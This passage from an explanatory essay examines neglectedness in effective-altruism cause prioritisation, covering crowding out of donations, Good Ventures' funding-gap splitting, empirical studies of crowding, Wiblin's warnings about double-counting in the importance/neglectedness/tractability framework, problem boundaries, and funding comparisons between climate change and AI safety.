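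In politics, a cause's supporters can attract more supporters. Some critics of neglectedness cite the abolition of slavery in the British Empire in 1833, which followed a long campaign by Quakers and evangelical Christians. Abolition shows that a broad coalition can succeed, but we can't tell from it how much difference one more campaigner made, or what the same person could have done for a less popular cause.

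### Sharing a funding gap

GiveWell faced the problem of crowding out when it advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell tracked $110.1 million in donations to its recommended charities in 2015, of which $70.4 million came from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures had promised to fill whatever gap remained, other donors could have given elsewhere without reducing the charities' funding.

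Good Ventures instead adopted a policy called "splitting". According to *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, Good Ventures would cover only 50% of a charity's funding gap and leave the rest for smaller donors. Karnofsky explained that GiveWell expected individual giving to grow, and thought it would grow less if Good Ventures always covered the whole gap.

In an invented example, a charity needs $10 million, each $1 million it receives does one unit of good, and small donors are willing to give it $4 million. If the foundation pays the whole $10 million, the small donors' money goes to causes that do a fifth as much good, for a total of 10.8 units. If the foundation pays $6 million, the small donors pay the rest, and the foundation spends its other $4 million on something 90% as good, the total is 13.6 units. But if the small donors give to the weaker causes anyway, the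 total drops to 10.4 units, slightly less than if the foundation had paid the full $10 million.

Ben Hoffman objected in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that the policy treated other donors as adversaries before they had done anything to deserve it. He also thought Good Ventures' fair share, given its size, was probably above 80%. In an earlier series of posts, *GiveWell*, he had argued that people who don't assume they are "extremely special" shouldn't worry much about crowding out others' giving. That is reasonable if the others would find something nearly as good to fund, but Karnofsky's case depended on their next choice being worse.

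Splitting is supposed to ensure that an extra dollar from a small donor raises a charity's income by a full dollar, but it can also fall short of this. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that an unfilled gap can carry over to the next year. ("Funging" means giving less because another donor has given more.) If the whole gap carries over, an extra dollar this year makes next year's gap a dollar smaller, so a foundation that pays half of each year's gap will give 50 cents less. The year after, it will give another 25 cents less, leaving only a quarter of the original dollar.

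Good Ventures dropped the approach in 2016. A note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) explains that the foundation now sets its budget for the top charities regardless of the size of their funding gaps. An extra dollar from a small donor should therefore displace less of the foundation's money, at least until the charities run out of good uses for more.

### How much crowding do researchers find?

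John List and David Lucking-Reiley directly tested crowding in in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002). They wrote to 3,000 households in Florida on behalf of a university raising money for computers, and randomly varied what share of the target the letter said the university had already secured. Raising that share from 10% to 67% increased donations nearly sixfold. Promising a refund if the campaign missed its target increased them by about 20%.

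This is strong evidence that early money can attract more money to a campaign with a clear goal. It also suggests that donors like to finish things, which would work against neglected problems that are far from any visible goal. The experiment didn't track what the households gave to other charities, so we can't tell how much of the extra money was new rather than diverted from them.

Government grants seem to reduce private donations. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), James Andreoni and Abigail Payne used data on more than 8,000 American charities and estimated that a grant displaces private donations worth about 75% of its value, almost entirely because charities that receive grants cut back on fundraising. A donor worried about crowding out might therefore do better to ask what a charity will do with its fundraising budget than to guess how other donors will react.

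Other studies disagree about the size of the effect and even its direction. In *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017), Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined the published estimates and found that an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in private donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in other studies. Neither figure is easy to apply to a choice between problems. Participants in experiments often know exactly how much the "government" has given, but real donors seldom do. Outside the laboratory, a famine or an epidemic can increase both government and private giving, which would hide any crowding out.

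Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and colleagues came closer to comparing problems in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019). They used quirks in the US National Institutes of Health's grant rules, which gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. Drug and biotechnology firms produced a net 2.7 more patents for each extra $10 million of public money, so public research did not, on balance, drive private invention away. But the study counted patents rather than treatments, and the average doesn't show whether the money had more effect in neglected areas than in crowded ones.

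## When does ranking by neglectedness mislead, and what care did Wiblin ask for?

People who use the ITN framework often skip the algebra, score each problem on each criterion and add up the scores. Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, warned that they can easily count the same fact three times.

Wiblin wanted to keep the framework. He thought that when data are scarce, it was quicker to use than making a persuasive cost-effectiveness estimate, and less vulnerable to one big mistake. But the criteria overlap as people ordinarily use the words. If nobody treats a disease, it stays widespread, so it scores well on importance. Nobody has tried the cheap treatments yet, so it scores well on tractability too. It also scores well on neglectedness itself, so neglect makes up most of the case for working on the disease instead of the intended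 third.

This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, cause X scores very high on neglectedness but middling on importance and tractability, while cause Y is crowded but scores high on the other two.

| | Neglectedness | Importance | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, counting neglect once | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Y, counting neglect once | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| X, counting neglect three times | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 |
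| Y, counting neglect three times | 4 | 7 | 7 | 18 |

On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, Y's one-point lead makes it about three times as good as X. But if neglectedness also influences the scores in the other columns, X looks about 3,000 times as good as Y.

Wiblin's remedy is to score importance and tractability while "controlling for" neglect. You ask how important the problem would be if nobody were working on it, or how it compares with other equally neglected problems, and then ask the same about tractability. He insisted on doing this for every option. If you corrected only X in the table, it would still beat Y by 19 to 18.

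80,000 Hours defines tractability by the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. If returns are logarithmic, that share is the same at every budget, which helps keep tractability separate from neglectedness. Somebody who instead scores tractability by how far an extra dollar would go has already counted neglectedness, and would count it twice by adding a separate neglectedness score.

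A commenter on the post found the remedy weird because you take your best estimate of how effective a cause is, break it into three factors and recombine them, losing information at each step, only to "end up back where you started". The complaint is fair if you already have such an estimate, but Wiblin was writing for people who don't. A more practical problem is that the hypothetical questions are hard to answer. For example, you might have to imagine how tractable global health would be if nobody had ever run a vaccination campaign.

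Another commenter thought neglectedness mattered only through its effect on importance and tractability, so it didn't strictly need its own score. The same person still started with neglectedness when choosing causes, and credited it with helping to identify pesticide poisoning, suicide and loneliness. These positions are compatible, since neglectedness can help find candidate causes without needing a separate score in the final comparison.

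### How big is the problem?

Wiblin's other warning was about importance. The charity GiveDirectly gives very poor people cash with no conditions attached. To score the importance of the problem it is solving, you could count everyone in extreme poverty who might benefit from cash transfers, or look at how poor its own recipients are.

Wiblin thought the right measure for GiveDirectly had changed over time. While it was still developing and studying cash transfers, a success might have helped all of the one to two billion people with extremely low incomes. By 2016 many or most people in development knew the arguments, and expanding GiveDirectly would teach them little new. The relevant measure was then how poor its recipients were compared with other people a donor could help. His general rule was to consider the whole problem when inventing something, and severity per recipient (or per dollar)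 when scaling up something that exists. He knew of no framework that compared the two kinds of work well.

A commenter thought the test should be whether work tackles a whole problem or helps one person at a time, not whether it is novel. This seems right, since persuading a government to adopt cash transfers nationwide doesn't require inventing anything, but the number of people it could reach is clearly relevant.

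Whichever measure you choose, the spending you count has to match it. If a donor assessing GiveDirectly uses the size of the whole problem of world poverty, but counts only GiveDirectly's budget as spending on it, world poverty will seem much more neglected than it is.

### Where does one problem end and another begin?

This mismatch is easy to miss when a field is vaguely defined. For example, advocates of "improving institutional decision-making" may estimate its importance by how much better the world would be if governments and other powerful institutions made saner decisions. To judge its neglectedness, they may then count only the people who use that phrase to describe their jobs. But civil service trainers, auditors and political scientists also improve decisions, and have probably taken some of the easy opportunities.

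A vague boundary can also make a problem look more promising without any change in the work. Suppose a project would vaccinate 100 people, and somebody redefines its goal to include 100,000 more people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important, and just as neglected, because hardly anyone spends money on the people in the war zone. Tractability ought to fall 1,000-fold, which would cancel the gain. But a scorer who relies on Thomas Kwa's rule of thumb, that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100, will lower it only 100-fold, so the project will look ten times better even though the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

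Critics illustrate the boundary problem with an extreme case, a cause that consists of helping one poor person. Suppose that poverty as a whole gets plenty of money, and that helping one poor person is exactly as cost-effective as helping another. If we define a cause as helping a particular person who receives no aid, that cause is completely neglected. Its ratio of importance to current spending is infinite, so it ranks first, even though by assumption a dollar does no more good there than anywhere else in poverty relief.

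Defenders reply that the infinity is an edge case. Economists' price elasticities break down in a similar way and remain useful. The defenders accept that what counts as a problem must have limits, but think it is still meaningful to compare malaria with diabetes.

This deals with the infinity but not with the choice of boundary. Suppose aid agencies spend $1 million in one poor district and $10,000 in another of the same size, and a dollar does equal good in both. Anyone who assumes that similar districts are equally tractable will rank the second 100 times higher. That error comes from assuming that returns diminish when they don't, so choosing sensible boundaries doesn't remove it.

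### Problems or solutions?

Some people would measure the neglectedness of solutions instead of causes, which can be large and vague. 80,000 Hours' own example of a crowded area, mass immunisation of children, is a solution to the problem of disease. If charities had spent the same money on less effective treatments, disease would be just as crowded, but immunisation would be an excellent opportunity.

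Nuclear war is a less hypothetical example. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. A donor who rejected the subject as crowded would never consider the work on food.

The same argument for solutions also included forest protection as an example of a neglected part of climate work, with only "a lonely few organizations" involved. A commenter corrected this, saying that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions such as forests, and recalled that donors give more to conservation than to all climate work. Narrowing the question doesn't help if the person asking it hasn't found the other funders.

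Defining a field narrowly can also hide competitors. A startup that builds sensors from aptamers (molecules that bind to a chosen target) has hardly any rivals among aptamer companies, but a great many among all the companies that sell laboratory tests.

For some decisions, it is still better to compare problems than particular solutions. A student can plan to spend twenty years on infectious disease, but nobody knows which treatments will be best to work on by then.

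People disagree about how much the choice of solution matters. Some people in effective altruism say the movement began with neglected solutions, since malaria nets were neglected even though global health never was. Others think most of the gain came from choosing to help the global poor. On their rough figures, giving cash to very poor people does about 100 times as much good as spending the same money on consumption in a rich country, and malaria nets do at least 1,000 times as much. Choosing whom to help would then account for a factor of 100, and choosing nets over cash for another factor of ten or so.

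Rich countries already give nearly $200 billion a year in official aid, so it seems odd to call the global poor neglected. Those who defend the label reply that much of this aid serves political goals, and that it is small beside a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Both sides can have the figures right, because they differ over whether to measure neglectedness by total funding or by funding relative to need.

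### "But that's not neglected"

In practice, people often dismiss a proposed project because its area isn't neglected, without looking at the project itself. A critic of this habit gives examples from two crowded fields. The world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme supported work on computational protein design that went on to win a Nobel Prize. US politics is a standard example of a crowded cause, yet people from effective altruism have funded or started polling and message-testing work that outperformed established organisations.

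Supporters of the heuristic reply that these successes were in neglected niches. They argue that every neglected field is part of some larger field that isn't neglected, so calling protein design crowded because scientific research is crowded is like calling shrimp welfare crowded because animal shelters get a lot of money.

The reply may be true, but it makes the heuristic less useful as a guide. If supporters can find a neglected niche around any success after the fact, then the crowdedness of science or politics should not have deterred anyone beforehand. Somebody had to find the niche by examining existing groups and noticing what they did badly or not at all.

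Neglectedness is still useful at that stage. If several think tanks were already planning a poll and had the money for it, paying for it yourself would change very little, however important the results. But the test there is whether someone else will do that particular piece of work, and total spending on politics is almost no help in judging that.

### Climate change and AI

80,000 Hours once listed the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year on climate change among the major arguments against working on it. Critics found this odd, since an entrepreneur wouldn't normally avoid an industry just because a lot of money was going into it. Nobody had shown that $8 billion was enough to use up the good opportunities. Some of the spending may even cancel out, because campaigners for and against nuclear power both add to the total. If the two sides offset each other exactly, their spending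 would make climate change look less neglected without bringing a solution any closer.

Critics also argued that spending on a problem should be compared with the amount needed to solve it. Climate change has received far more money than AI safety, but it may not have received a larger share of what it needs. This strengthens the case for climate change less than it seems to, because if one problem costs 100 times as much to solve as another, then at the same stage of progress a dollar solves about a hundredth as much of it. The more expensive problem would have to be 100 times as important to be equally good value.

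80,000 Hours replied that such complications probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing the order. It added that its all-things-considered view of the gap was already narrower than a naive use of the framework would imply. Adjusting a rough score in this way is reasonable, but readers of the published scores couldn't see the judgement that set the ranking. Some may have taken the ranking too literally. Paul Lang, commenting on Wiblin's post in 2023, worried that the framework was creating a hierarchy of prestige, in which young people chose a highly ranked cause over one that suited them and failed a few years later.

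AI safety has become less neglected. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and a 2025 count came to 1,100. In 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) put the number working on major AI risks at a few thousand. They still call the problem neglected because far more people work on climate change and the environment (the Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000). The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though some grants appear twice and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion seems to include other catastrophic risks. If returns are logarithmic, a threefold rise in funding cuts the value of the next dollar by about two thirds. That rise lowers AI safety's score by only about one point on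 80,000 Hours' scale, too little to close a wide gap with climate change.

The choice of what to count could matter more. The 2025 count covers only organisations that present their work as AI safety, so it misses many researchers who make AI systems more reliable but don't call their work AI safety. Future money matters too, for the reason Cotton-Barratt gave. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that $37 billion to $100 billion a year could become available for philanthropy of all kinds. If AI safety got 5% of the lower figure, that would match what Manifund's funders expect to give this year.

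### Estimating the next dollar directly

One proposal is to use the framework only for initial sorting. You start by comparing importance with current spending, then ask whether anything else, such as political opposition or the need for many countries to cooperate, is serious enough to change the order. Nuclear power, for instance, gets less support than renewable energy, but it may also be less popular at any level of funding. Some problems will rank higher than others on every factor. For close or expensive decisions, you drop the scores and estimate what the next dollar would do.

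Defenders of the full framework doubt that this is easier. In AI safety, for instance, they feel better able to guess what doubling resources would achieve than how much good $1,000 would do. Critics reply that you can't guess what a doubling would achieve without some idea of what a solution would cost.

The economist Lant Pritchett's case for research on economic growth is an example of a direct estimate. He compares this research with the Graduation approach, an anti-poverty programme that produced about $1,720 of benefits for each $1,000 spent, averaged over five countries. To estimate the cost of economics, he supposes that the world has 40,000 economists (twice the membership of the American Economic Association), each costing $150,000 a year. That comes to $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in extra output.

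If the only effect of all those economists, over all those years, was to make China's change of strategy 4 percentage points more likely, the expected gain would be 4% of $14 trillion, or $560 billion. That is about $1.87 for each dollar spent, slightly better than the Graduation approach. This calculation does not use the neglectedness of economics.

The result depends on the 4 points, which are a guess. The break-even figure is about 3.7 points, and at 1 point economics returns only 47 cents on the dollar. Supporters think the true figure is much higher than 4. Sceptics answer that Chinese leaders didn't need economists to see that the West was rich. The calculation also leaves out any good economists did outside China, and any harm they did there by giving bad advice.

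Even if the guess is right, $1.87 is the average return on 50 years of economics. A donor today wants to know what one more economist would add to the existing 40,000. That economist could add far less than the average if others have already made the most persuasive arguments for growth, or more if very few economists work on growth in the countries that are still poor. To find out, the donor would have to ask how many already do.
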